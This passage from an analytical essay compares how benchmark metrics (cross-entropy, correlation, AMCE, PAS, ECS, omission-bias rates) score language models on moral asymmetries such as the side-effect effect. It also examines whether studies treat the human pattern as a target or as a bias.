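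−[*a* ln *x* + (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *x*)]

Lower scores are better. Averaged over both stories, the copy scores 0.505, the lowest possible value here. This minimum is above zero because people disagree with one another. The 50/50 model scores 0.693 and the 23/23 model 0.896. The exaggerator's score is infinite because it gives zero probability to answers that 18% of people chose in one story and 23% in the other. Even a slightly softer exaggerator, with shares of 99% and 1%, scores 0.952, worse than both symmetric models.

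This holds only if the reference is the full distribution. Some designers calculate cross-entropy against the majority label alone, so the score is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that label. The exaggerator then gets a perfect score of 0, the copy gets 0.230, and the symmetric models get 0.693 and 0.866. Two benchmarks that both report "cross-entropy" can therefore rank the exaggerator differently, last if the reference is the full distribution and first if it is the majority label.

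Real models can resemble the exaggerator. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that larger models agreed with people's answers more often, with GPT-4o-Mini highest at 0.65. But the GPT and Claude 4.5 models had high cross-entropy, which the study attributes to overconfidence. On a measure of hesitation called boundary mass, people scored 0.6 and these models scored 0.2 or less. Claude 3 Haiku agreed with people less often (0.45) but had a low cross-entropy of 0.762 and hesitated nearly as much as people did. Similarly, in the most divided dilemmas in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, even the best models frequently settled on one answer, usually "acceptable".

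### Correlation

Early comparisons between models and people often relied on correlation. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Danica Dillion and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.95 between people's moral ratings and those of GPT-3.5. The result raised hopes that models could replace participants in some studies.

Pearson's correlation, the usual kind, measures how well a straight line describes the relation between two sets of numbers. It equals 1 whenever the model's ratings are the human ratings multiplied by any positive number, with any constant added. Doubling all the differences between the model's ratings of different cases, or dividing them all by ten, doesn't change the correlation.

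On the chairman pair alone, the copy and the exaggerator both have a correlation of 1, because two points always lie on a line and both models' lines slope upward. Adding the soldiers stories gives four items, with human shares of 82%, 23%, 77% and 30%. An exaggerator that answers 100%, 0%, 100% and 0% still has a correlation of 0.99. A model whose answers are only a tenth as far from 50% as the human shares would answer 53.2%, 47.3%, 52.7% and 48%. Its correlation with people is 1, even though it barely distinguishes between the stories. If it gave all four stories the same share, the correlation would be undefined because its answers wouldn't vary.

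Nie and colleagues also report the *area under the curve*, which shares this weakness. It is the chance that a model gives a higher probability of "yes" to a random story that people answered with yes than to a random story they answered with no, with a tie counting as half. Because only the order of the probabilities matters, the copy and the exaggerator get 1 on the chairman pair, as would a model at 51% and 50%. Both symmetric models get 0.5, the same as guessing.

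A model's moral ratings can correlate highly with people's even if the model exaggerates how good or bad actions are. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Matthew Grizzard and colleagues had 940 people rate 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations, then compared the averages with predictions from two older models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did and bad actions as worse.

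The two models also used few distinct scores across all the situations, nine for one and 16 for the other, while the human averages took 57 different values. The models therefore gave identical scores to some situations that people rated very differently. If two such situations formed a matched pair, the model would be symmetric on it, and you couldn't tell this from the high overall correlation.

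### The asymmetry itself as a number

The *average marginal component effect*, or AMCE, measures an asymmetry directly, whereas the formulas so far compare answers to single cases and register it only indirectly. The AMCE is the change in the share of "yes" answers when a feature is present, averaged over whatever else varies between the cases. With a harmful side effect as the feature, people's AMCE on the chairman pair is 0.82 − 0.23 = 0.59. The copy also has an AMCE of 0.59, the exaggerator has 1, and both symmetric models have 0.

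*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* reports this measure for dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Most of the GPT-4o models tested favored law-abiding people far more strongly than human participants did (0.8 versus 0.4). They also favored humans over pets more strongly (0.9 versus 0.6), but age made less difference to them (0.2 versus 0.5). A mean error would have combined these exaggerated and weakened preferences into one number.

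An AMCE becomes a human-likeness score only if the designer takes the difference between the model's value and people's. The symmetric models then score worst again, at a distance of 0.59 from the human value, compared with 0.41 for the exaggerator and 0 for the copy. Each distance is exactly twice that model's mean absolute error. The advantage of AMCEs is that readers can see the two values separately. A reader who sees 0.59 for people and 0 for the model knows which distinction the model doesn't draw and can judge whether that is a fault.

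*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* found that how well models agreed with people on the basic scenarios was partly independent of whether the models responded to added context as people did. A model can thus match many human verdicts and still react differently to the features that change people's judgments. This is a reason to look at how a model's answers change with context, as well as at the answers themselves.

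The AMCE doesn't measure the level of the answers, so the 50/50 model and the 23/23 model get the same AMCE. It also averages over cases in which a feature may work differently. Personal force, for example, matters to people only when the agent intends the harm, so in a benchmark with equal numbers of intended and unintended harms, its AMCE would be about half its effect in the intended cases. And if stories that contain a feature also tend to differ from the rest in some other way, the feature's AMCE can include the effect of that other difference. This is a concern for collections like *MoCa*, whose 62 moral stories come from four papers. Two experts marked which factors each story contains, but this doesn't ensure that the factors are balanced across the stories.

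### Whether an experiment would reach the same conclusion

Liu and colleagues compare whole experiments. Their *Probability Alignment Score*, or PAS, estimates the probability that the human data and the model's data support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. They calculate it in three steps:

1. **Find the strength of the evidence.** The *Bayes factor* is the number of times more probable the data are if the effect exists than if it doesn't. For a yes-or-no comparison between two groups, Liu and colleagues approximate it as exp((χ² − ln *n*) / 2). Here *n* is the number of participants, and χ² is a standard statistic that grows as the groups' answers move apart.
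2. **Turn it into a probability.** Starting from even odds, a Bayes factor *B* makes the probability of an effect *B* / (1 + *B*).
3. **Compare people with the model.** If this probability is *H* for the human data and *M* for the model's data, the score is *HM* + (1 − *H*)(1 − *M*).

With 39 people per group, the chairman experiment has a χ² of 27.2 and a Bayes factor of about 91,000, so *H* is practically 1 and the score reduces to *M*. The copy and the exaggerator both score 1.00. A symmetric model that gives equally many "intentional" answers in both groups has a χ² of 0 and a Bayes factor of 1/√78, or 0.11, so *M* and its score are both 0.10. Random variation between its simulated groups would usually raise this score a little.

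Even the 0.10 depends on the size of the experiment. It equals 1 / (1 + √*n*), because finding no difference in a small sample is weak evidence that none exists. With 10,000 participants, the same symmetric model would get 0.01. If the human evidence is evenly balanced (*H* = 0.5), any answer gets 0.5. But Liu and colleagues selected studies with strong, replicated effects, so this would seldom help a symmetric model.

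Exaggerating the asymmetry can even raise a model's score. Knobe's soldiers experiment had only 42 participants and a χ² of 9.5, which makes *H* about 0.95. A model that reproduces the human results exactly has the same value for *M* and scores 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.90. A model that exaggerates the asymmetry produces stronger evidence than people did, so its *M* is nearly 1 and it scores 0.95.

Liu and colleagues' worked example doesn't fit the simple formula. It concerns the false consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their choices. The human effect is near certain (*H* ≈ 1) and the model's probability is 0.13, so the score should be 0.13, but the paper gives 0.20. In practice, Liu and colleagues use a version with three outcomes: an effect in the human direction, an effect in the opposite direction and no effect. They multiply the human probability of each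 outcome by the model's, then add the three products.

If the model's 0.13 is divided between the two directions, the three-way version can't give more than 0.13 either. Starting each outcome at a probability of one third would give about 0.20, provided the model's weak effect pointed the same way as people's, but the paper's description of this version includes no such starting point. The choice of reading hardly matters for a symmetric model on the chairman pair, where it scores 0.05 under the first and 0.09 under the second, compared with 0.10 under the simple formula.

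A second measure, the *Effect Consistency Score* or ECS, asks whether the model's effects are as large as people's. It needs several effects, which it expresses in a common unit. Let the human effects have mean μ and standard deviation σ, let the model's have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and let *r* be the correlation between them. Then:

ECS = *r* × 2σ*s* / (σ² + *s*² + (μ − *m*)²)

The fraction equals 1 only if the means and standard deviations match. It corrects the main weakness of correlation. For example, if the human effects are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, a model that doubles all three has a correlation of 1 but an ECS of 0.36.

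The chairman pair has an effect size of 1.5 in this unit. Suppose a benchmark combines it with two invented effects of 0.5 and 1.0, which all four models copy exactly. The copy gets an ECS of 1. Nobody in the exaggerator's groups gives the minority answer, so its effect on the chairman pair would be infinite. The usual correction of adding half a response to every cell makes the effect 4.8, which gives an ECS of 0.28. Both symmetric models have an effect of 0 on the pair and get −0.29. Exaggeration doesn't lower the PAS, but it lowers the ECS heavily, though less than rejecting the asymmetry does.

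The penalty for rejecting an asymmetry grows with the size of the human effect, and the side-effect effect is a large one. A model that copied the chairman effect and the 1.0 effect but showed no asymmetry for the smallest effect would have an ECS of 0.86.

| Measure | Copy (82/23) | Exaggerator (100/0) | 50/50 model | 23/23 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-label accuracy | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
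| Agreement with an "ambiguous" class | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Mean absolute error (lower is closer) | 0 | 0.205 | 0.295 | 0.295 |
| Mean squared error (lower is closer) | 0 | 0.043 | 0.088 | 0.174 |
| Cross-entropy against human shares (lower is closer) | 0.505 | infinite | 0.693 | 0.896 |
| Correlation on this pair | 1 | 1 | undefined | undefined |
| AMCE (people: 0.59) | 0.59 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
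| PAS, simple formula | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| ECS with two other effects | 1 | 0.28 | −0.29 | −0.29 |

Most of these measures give the two symmetric models the same score, although the 50/50 model is evenly split and the 23/23 model leans strongly towards "not intentional". Of the three that separate them, the "ambiguous" class scores the 23/23 model as closer to people, while squared error and cross-entropy score the 50/50 model as closer.

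### How much one pair can move a total

Benchmarks usually publish an average over many items, so any one pair has little effect on the score. Suppose the chairman stories are two of 62 items, the number of moral stories in *MoCa*, and a symmetric model matches people exactly on the other 60. Its total error is still at least 0.59, but its mean absolute error over the 62 items can be as low as about 0.01. Its majority-label accuracy falls by one item, or 1.6 percentage points. If the human shares have a mean of one half and a standard deviation of 0.25 across the items, answering 50/50 on both chairman stories lowers the model's correlation with people from 1 to about 0.98.

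Differences of this size are too small to distinguish from noise. Nie and colleagues collected 25 answers per story, so even a model that knew the true shares in the population would have an error of about 0.08 on an evenly divided story from sampling alone. The 95% confidence interval for their best model's agreement on the moral stories is ±8.9 percentage points. Nobody could tell from a model's total score that it rejected the side-effect effect entirely.

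The minimum penalty grows with the share of contested pairs in the benchmark. If a fifth of the items belonged to pairs with a gap like the chairman's, a symmetric model's mean absolute error would be at least 0.2 × 0.295 = 0.059. *HumanStudy-Bench* gives each of its twelve studies the same weight, so a score of 0.10 instead of 1 on the whole of Knobe's study would lower a model's total PAS by 0.075. A contested asymmetry therefore barely affects a model's rank in a large mixed benchmark but is quite important in a small one built from famous experiments. Reporting scores for the contested pairs separately removes this dependence on the other items.

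If a benchmark contains only one case of a pair, no formula can show whether a model draws the distinction. The dilemmas in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* are separate posts from an online advice forum, so a harmful act generally has no matching omission to compare it with. The 23/23 model would match people perfectly if it were scored only on the chairman's help story. If it were scored only on the harm story, it would miss by 59 points and appear less likely than people to call any act intentional.

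## How existing benchmarks treat an asymmetry: as a target or as a bias

Researchers disagree about whether a model should reproduce asymmetries in human judgment. Some treat the human pattern as the target, while others call it a bias and try to remove it. Researchers have treated the side-effect effect both ways, so it is the clearest example of why this choice matters.

### One effect, two opposite scores

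Liu and colleagues count a model as successful on Knobe's study if it reproduces the side-effect effect, the gap between people's judgments of harm and help. Models do unusually well by this measure. They averaged 0.968 in the wording check, compared with 0.397 for single models across the whole of *HumanStudy-Bench*. The average was still 0.924 when the researchers paraphrased the stories and 0.916 when they replaced names with generic descriptions.

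Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the same effect as a defect and try to remove it. They used 80 short stories, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether Bill caused the deaths intentionally. Raimondi and colleagues collected 283 answers per story from each model, then subtracted the average rating for helpful effects from the average for harmful ones. They count a positive gap as bias.

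The paper tested two versions of each model. A *pretrained* model has only learned to predict the next word in large amounts of text. *Fine-tuning* trains it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The three pretrained models in the main study had gaps between 0.06 and 0.51 points. After fine-tuning, the gaps were 1.60 for Llama, 1.67 for Mistral and 3.83 for Gemma.

Raimondi and colleagues tried to remove the gap by changing the models' internal states. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, to the next. The researchers gave the same story to the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of a model, replaced the fine-tuned version's activations at one layer with the pretrained version's, and let the remaining fine-tuned layers produce the answer. They repeated this for every layer. At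 the most effective layer, the gap fell to 0.00 in Llama and Mistral and to 0.03 in Gemma.

For comparison, the paper cites an earlier study in which people rated harmful effects at 7.62 and helpful ones at 4.47, a gap of 3.15. With this human gap, the same models can be scored with the asymmetry as a target or as a bias. The last column of the table is calculated from the published gaps.

| Model | Gap between harm and help | Distance from people's gap |
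|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned | 3.08 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned | 3.83 | 0.68 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 1.60 | 1.55 |
| Gemma 2 9B, pretrained | 0.51 | 2.64 |
| Gemma 2 27B, fine-tuned | 6.07 | 2.92 |
| Gemma 2 9B, activations replaced | 0.03 | 3.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, activations replaced | 0.00 | 3.15 |

The models with replaced activations rank best in the table if the gap is treated as a bias, and worst if the target is the gap people show. The smallest Gemma model matches people almost exactly, but only two models in the table count as more biased. Small differences in the last column mean little because the human figure comes from 22 people who rated 20 of the 80 stories, and Raimondi and colleagues offer it only as a rough reference. Still, no plausible error in that figure would make the two rankings agree.

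The gap also doesn't show how high the ratings themselves are, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean less bias. Fine-tuned Mistral's gap is about half of people's, but it rates both harmful side effects (8.06 versus 7.62) and helpful ones (6.39 versus 4.47) as more intentional than people do. Its gap is smaller because its ratings exceed people's by more for the helpful ones. If "not intentional" is the correct answer in both cases, Mistral is further from the truth than people are in both.

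Liu and colleagues can use people's answers as a target without showing that those answers are right, but calling the effect a bias requires an argument. Raimondi and colleagues point out that the agent's intention is the same in both cases. This is only one premise of the argument that people are making an error, and Knobe's own account also starts from a chairman whose attitude is the same in both stories. While the dispute over "intentionally" remains open, calling the effect a "moral bias" assumes one side's view.

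### What a high score is meant to show

*HumanStudy-Bench* also rewards models for reproducing what almost everyone agrees are errors. It includes a classic experiment on anchoring, in which people judge whether a quantity is above or below some number, and their own estimates then shift towards that number. A model scores well only if its estimates shift in the same way. A high score therefore doesn't show good judgment, and Liu and colleagues claim only that it shows "human-likeness". They add that even this has a limited scope, because the experiments date from 1946 to 2007 and used Western, educated participants.

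The meaning of a low score depends on the prompt. In three of the four setups, the prompt tells the model that it is taking part in a psychology experiment as a human participant, and two of these add a personal profile. A model that shows no side-effect effect in these setups has failed at the task it was given. In the fourth setup, the prompt only tells the model to follow the experimenter's instructions and answer briefly. A model that answers "not intentional" to both chairman stories may be giving the answer it has the best reasons for, but it gets the same low score. The instruction to act as a participant, without a profile, made little difference on average (0.009 points), so models seem to respond to the two prompts in much the same way.

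Models also reach the human conclusion more easily than they match the pattern of effect sizes. On the Effect Consistency Score, which compares effect sizes across experiments, the best combination of model and prompt got 0.265. Liu and colleagues estimate that a perfect replication with human samples of the original size would get about 0.928.

Nie and colleagues are more cautious about whether a match is desirable, so they use the word "agreement". *MoCa* dates from 2023, and the models it tested have since been replaced, but its way of reporting results is still useful. It contains 144 stories about causes as well as a set of moral stories. In one moral story, a teenager is about to set off explosives by accident, and you can save yourself and a crowd only by dropping a cinderblock on his head. Of the respondents, 72% found this permissible. The story combines several features that affect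 people's judgments: the death is a means of saving others, it involves personal force, and the teenager would have died anyway. Nie and colleagues therefore calculate an AMCE for each feature.

Nie and colleagues accept a mismatch between models and people on one feature. People were more willing to permit a harmful act when it also saved the agent, while GPT-4, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 favored acts that benefited others. Nie and colleagues comment that we may want this from models, since models are lifeless systems. They also cite a study of self-driving cars in which what people would do themselves differed sharply from what they wanted others to do. So the human answer can itself depend on whether people imagine themselves as the agent or as an observer.

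They don't say whether a match would be desirable on the other features. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 shared people's greater reluctance to use personal force. No model clearly shared people's preference for harm as a side effect over harm as a means. If these estimates are right, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had picked up the personal-force distinction, which hardly anyone defends, but missed the distinction between means and side effects, which has serious defenders. A single agreement score would give them credit for the first and penalize them for missing the second, but readers couldn't tell from the score which distinction the models had missed.

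Another result suggests that a model can agree with people more often without sharing their distinctions. Nie and colleagues used an automatic search to find prompts that would bring a model's answers closer to people's. For an early version of GPT-3.5, the best prompt for the moral stories was "James is a consequentialist." *Consequentialism* is the view that only outcomes matter morally, so personal force and whether a death is a means or a side effect don't matter in themselves. Yet the prompt raised agreement from 32.3% to 40.4%. The area under the curve fell from 0.67 to 0.46, so the model became worse than chance at telling the stories people answered with yes from those they answered with no. Agreement probably rose because the model's answers moved towards the middle, where they match the many stories labeled "ambiguous".

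The word "agreement" keeps readers from mistaking the score for a measure of correctness only if people who reuse the data keep the word. Nie and colleagues submitted an earlier version of the dataset to BIG-Bench, a large shared collection of tests for language models, and anyone who reuses the stories can call the same number "accuracy."

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* gives a moral reason for wanting models to match people. Its dilemmas come from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers collected 22,451 posts, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them, and kept the 7.2% that the model no longer recognized as coming from the forum. These dilemmas came with 51,776 human judgments. GPT models differed from the split in human judgments by about 25 percentage points on average, and a panel mixing several models' answers differed by 22 points. On the dilemmas that divided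 people most evenly, these differences grew to 34 and about 30 points.

The researchers argue that people who ask for moral advice in an unclear situation benefit from hearing a range of views. This is a good reason for a model to convey that people disagree, but a weaker reason for it to reproduce the exact share of people who hold each view. If 70% of commenters approve of something, a reply that explains both sides serves the user just as well as one that has a 70% chance of saying "acceptable". The researchers acknowledge that most users see only one reply, and suggest that it could combine several perspectives.

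They also reduced the average difference between the model and people from 22 points to 8. For each query, they drew a few values from those that commenters tended to mention on that topic and told the model to judge the dilemma by them. The model got closer to people because the prompt included information about how people reason, so the improvement doesn't show any change in what the model would conclude without that information. This doesn't matter for predicting people's verdicts, but neither figure measures whether the model judges well.

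### "Amplified" and "wrong"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compare models with people in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, but they call the human tendency to favor inaction a bias. According to the preprint, they gave 22 realistic dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. Some prompts asked the models for advice, and others asked them to answer as a research participant would. In dilemmas that set self-interest against the greater good, the models were more altruistic than people. In dilemmas that set costs and benefits against a moral rule, the models favored inaction more strongly than people did, and a preregistered second study with 490 participants found the same.

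Nie and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern two years earlier in a small set of explanations from Claude, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models tended to stay passive even when acting would have saved more people.

However, endorsing inaction in a single dilemma doesn't establish a preference for inaction. If acting would break a rule against killing, the model may simply be following the rule. According to Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) in *OMIT the Action*, Cheung and colleagues addressed this by using 13 pairs of stories in which doing nothing leads to one outcome in the first version and the opposite outcome in the second. A model that favors inaction in both versions can't be choosing by outcome.

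Calling a model's tendency a "bias" compares the model with the correct answer, while saying the model "amplifies" a tendency compares it with people. Let *h* be the size of people's tendency and *m* the size of the model's, both above zero. The model is off by *m* from the correct answer and by |*m* − *h*| from people. A model with no such tendency is off by *h* from people, so a model that amplifies the tendency is closer to people than an unbiased one as long as *m* is less than 2*h*. For example, the largest Gemma model's gap on the side-effect effect is 6.07, almost double the human gap of 3.15, but this model is still closer to people than the models whose gap Raimondi and colleagues removed.

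Evidence that models amplify a human tendency therefore doesn't establish whether they are wrong, because the same data are compatible with different moral views. If harm by action is no worse than equal harm by inaction, people are mistaken and the models are more mistaken. If the distinction matters about as much as people think, the models give it too much weight. But a philosopher who believes that ordinary people are too ready to sacrifice one person for several could say that the models are closer to the truth than the participants.

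Cheung and colleagues can't be counting every departure from human judgment as a bias either. The models they tested are more altruistic than people, but the preprint's summary doesn't list this among the biases. Like Nie and colleagues with their self-sacrificing models, they seem to have a view about which departures are welcome. That's reasonable, but it is a moral view, which comparing models with people can't establish.

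Their second study also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so the phrasing of the question influenced their decisions even when the physical action stayed the same. People showed no such tendency. If someone asks a model whether she should report a colleague, and then whether she should refrain from reporting him, a model that answers "no" to both has ruled out everything she could do. No moral theory gives weight to the grammar of a question, so this effect is a clear error, like order effects.

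PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* quotes Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, warning people not to rely uncritically on advice from language models. The models' tendency to say "no" alone justifies that warning, whatever one thinks about acts and omissions.

Sensitivity to wording is a problem whether a study treats an asymmetry as a target or as a bias. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers to moral questions. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments can't be upheld. A match with human judgments or a departure from them could be a side effect of how the options were labeled or phrased, so researchers need to vary both before interpreting the result.

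### Answering "no" to both versions

Lee and colleagues test for omission bias on many more pairs than Cheung and colleagues did. They started with 680 ambiguous dilemmas from MoralChoice, an earlier benchmark, and had a language model rewrite each one in two mirrored versions. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer that is lying on the road in pain, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for the driver's word, and the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop the friend. Answering "no" leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second.

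Because the questions are mirrored, a model that gives no weight to the difference between acting and not acting has to answer "yes" once and "no" once. Such answers are *frame-consistent*, meaning that the model favors the same outcome whether it results from acting or from not acting. Lee and colleagues count two "no" answers as omission bias and two "yes" answers as action bias. Every pair falls into one of these three classes, so the rates add up to 1, apart from rounding.

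| Model | Omission-bias rate | Action-bias rate | Frame-consistent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.550 | 0.009 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.491 | 0.050 | 0.459 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.450 | 0.023 | 0.528 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.298 | 0.046 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.274 | 0.084 | 0.642 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.165 | 0.014 | 0.821 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.110 | 0.046 | 0.844 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.063 | 0.227 | 0.710 |

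In all three model families with two sizes, the larger model has the lower omission-bias rate. Gemini has the lowest rate, but it answers "yes" to both versions far more often than any other model, so it is less frame-consistent than the larger Llama and Qwen models. For this reason, Lee and colleagues warn against reading a low rate as robustness.

The rates come from a selected set of hard cases. To choose them, Lee and colleagues had a language model answer each pair in five roles: a utilitarian, a Kantian, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and a contractualist. They kept only the 218 pairs on which at least one role consistently favored one outcome and another consistently favored the opposite. The eight models' average omission-bias rate was about 0.30 on these pairs and about 0.12 on the excluded ones.

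In their ethics statement, Lee and colleagues write that the rate "does not imply that either action or inaction is morally superior." They are right that calling two "no" answers a bias doesn't commit anyone to the view that acting is better. But it does imply that the verdict on an outcome shouldn't depend on whether the agent brings it about or lets it happen, which defenders of the distinction between doing and allowing deny.

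A case with higher stakes shows how two "no" answers can be coherent. Suppose that killing one person would save five others. In the first version, he lives unless the agent orders the killing. In the second, someone else is about to kill him, and the five will die if the agent prevents it. Someone who agrees with Foot that the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to help can refuse both to give the order and to step in. Giving the order would make her responsible for a killing, and her principle doesn't require her to prevent someone else's killing when five people would die as a result. Both answers follow from the same principle about what she may do, even though the five die in the first version and live in the second.

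The selection procedure doesn't allow for this position. Lee and colleagues assume that anyone who applies a moral theory consistently will favor the same outcome in both versions, and when they look for philosophical conflict, they disregard a role's answers if it says "no" to both. The assumption holds for utilitarianism, which judges actions by their outcomes, but not for theories that restrict what a person may do herself without requiring her to minimize the same actions by others. Many Kantians hold a theory of this kind.

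The defense doesn't work for every pair. A quick death is probably good for the injured deer, so a strict duty not to harm can't easily explain why the driver should refuse to ask for it. A model would contradict itself if it answered "no" the first time because the deer should live and "no" the second time because it should die. Yes-or-no answers can't reveal this contradiction, but the model's stated reasons might.

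The two versions also differ in more than action and inaction. In the second, the friend has already decided to kill the deer, so doing nothing also respects that decision. Lee and colleagues' introductory example has the same problem. They worry about a model that advises letting a scheduled operation go ahead but advises against scheduling one when the patient's condition is the same. But an operation usually gets onto the schedule because a doctor recommended it and the patient agreed, so the schedule is evidence for operating. A cleaner pair would have a default that reflects nobody's judgment, such as a machine that starts or stops at random.

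In both of the deer questions, "no" means inaction, so a model that tends to answer "no" regardless of content will be scored as omission-biased even if it has no preference for inaction. Most of the models that Cheung and colleagues tested did lean towards "no", so some of the measured rate of omission bias could come from this habit. Wording half the questions so that "no" means action ("Will you let your friend go ahead?") would separate the habit from a preference for inaction.

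The study also had no human participants, so we don't know whether a rate of 0.30 is higher or lower than people's rate on the same pairs. The rate therefore can't show whether models amplify a human tendency, or whether a frame-consistent model is more or less like people than the others.

Lee and colleagues also tried four prompts for reducing the omission-bias rate. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered the average rate, as did asking it to state a moral principle and then apply it. Both prompts produced more frame-consistent answers, but also more cases of "yes" to both versions. Asking the model to argue against its first answer raised the average, as did asking it to imagine the mirrored version before answering. The last result is surprising if saying "no" twice is only a slip, since thinking about the other version should help expose it. Lee and colleagues suspect that a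 model may lean towards inaction early and then rationalize it. Alternatively, the model's reasoning may support inaction in both versions. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, partly because the model had to imagine the other version rather than read it.

### Symmetry from missing the difference

A model can also avoid being labelled biased if its ratings don't depend on what changed between the two cases. Raimondi and colleagues describe the pretrained models in their study as unbiased. One of them, Mistral, gave harmful side effects an average intentionality rating of 3.61 and helpful ones 3.55. Mistral may treat the two kinds of effect as equally intentional. But because a pretrained model has learned to continue text, not to answer questions, it might also produce similar numbers whatever the story said.

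People tend to pick out abnormal events as causes. The smaller models in *MoCa* didn't, and Nie and colleagues suggest that they may have been unable to do the necessary reasoning. They also asked four models to explain ten answers on each task that didn't match people's. The small text-curie-001 misstated the facts in eight of the causal stories and three of the moral ones, while GPT-4 did so in none. A benchmark that treats the preference for abnormal causes as a bias would have given text-curie-001 credit for not showing it.

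Raimondi and colleagues suggest that pretrained models absorb a latent asymmetry from human text, and that fine-tuning brings it out by rewarding coherent evaluations that people prefer. This explanation leaves open whether the asymmetry is a bias, because fine-tuning may be teaching the models either a human prejudice or how competent speakers use the word "intentionally".

Replacing the activations can't show that the asymmetry sits in that one layer either. According to the published algorithm, the fine-tuned model's later layers continue from the pretrained model's activations alone, so the replacement discards what the fine-tuned model's earlier layers had computed about the story. This makes it less surprising that the gap disappears. A model would also get a gap of 0.00 by giving every story the same number.

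Raimondi and colleagues checked whether the altered models still worked in general. Accuracy averaged over four standard tests fell by at most 1.5 percentage points, but some individual scores changed more. Mistral's accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 55.9% to 46.1%, while its results on two other tests improved. The replacement evidently changed much more than judgments about side effects.

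Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) state the general point in their title, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. A benchmark designer can check whether this applies to a moral asymmetry by adding control pairs, in which nobody disputes the moral difference. In one control story, Bill releases the gadget because he wants the babies to die. In the other, he has no idea that it could hurt anyone. A model that rates these two alike can't tell a planned killing from an accident, so its symmetry on the original stories is no evidence that it rejects the side-effect effect. If a model clearly separates the control stories but still rates harmful and helpful side effects alike, it is much more likely to be rejecting the effect.

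### Which model each study favors

The table shows what each study compares a model's answers with, how it labels the human pattern, and which model would come out best.

| Study | Reference | Label for the human pattern | Model that comes out best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Results of published experiments | Success, as "human-likeness" | One that shows the side-effect effect, at human size if effect sizes count too |
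| Nie and colleagues | 25 people's answers to each story | "Agreement", not necessarily better | One that gives people's answers, including "ambiguous" where they are split |
| *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* | Shares of forum users who approve | Alignment with a range of human views | One whose answers divide as the users' do |
| Cheung and colleagues | Equal treatment of action and inaction, with US participants for comparison | Bias, which models amplify | One that favors neither inaction nor the word "no" |
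| Lee and colleagues | The model's own answer to the mirrored question | Bias, with a disclaimer about which option is better | One that is always frame-consistent, whichever outcome it favors |
| Raimondi and colleagues | A gap of zero between harm and help | Bias | Any symmetric model, including one that ignores the story |

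## Checking whether a match reflects human-like judgment

A model that shows the side-effect effect does well as a simulated participant, but a high score doesn't show why its answers match people's. The model may give one fixed answer every time, attribute different motives to the people in the story, respond to the layout of the question, or repeat a published result from its training text. Few evaluations check for these possibilities. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and found that the papers focus mainly on whether models match human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios.

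Under one testable definition, a model's judgment is human-like if its answers change when people's would, stay the same when people's would, and go together with similar assessments of what the agent knew and wanted. A model could meet this definition and still compute its answers very differently from a human brain.

### Answers that hardly vary

An early test of GPT-3.5 shows that uniform answers can be misleading. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) gave text-davinci-003 a set of 14 studies that a large replication project had run on people. They presented each version of the chairman story 520 times and asked how much blame or praise he deserved, on a seven-point scale. The model gave him the highest blame rating in all 520 runs of the harm version and the highest praise rating in 516 runs (99.2%) of the help version.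 People also blamed him heavily for the harm, but only 49% of the 4,000 in the replication project chose the highest rating.

Park and colleagues call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered as if a question that divides people had one right answer. It affected six of the 14 studies.

At first, the model appeared to show no asymmetry, since blame and praise both averaged about 7. But when the researchers reversed the order of the praise options, 96% of runs gave no praise at all. The model had nearly always picked whichever praise option came last. Reversing the blame options made little difference, with 94% of runs still giving the highest blame. The gap between average blame and average praise grew from 0.04 points to about 5.4, close to the maximum of 6. A benchmark could have recorded the model as either symmetric or extremely exaggerated in its asymmetry, depending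 on how it listed the options.

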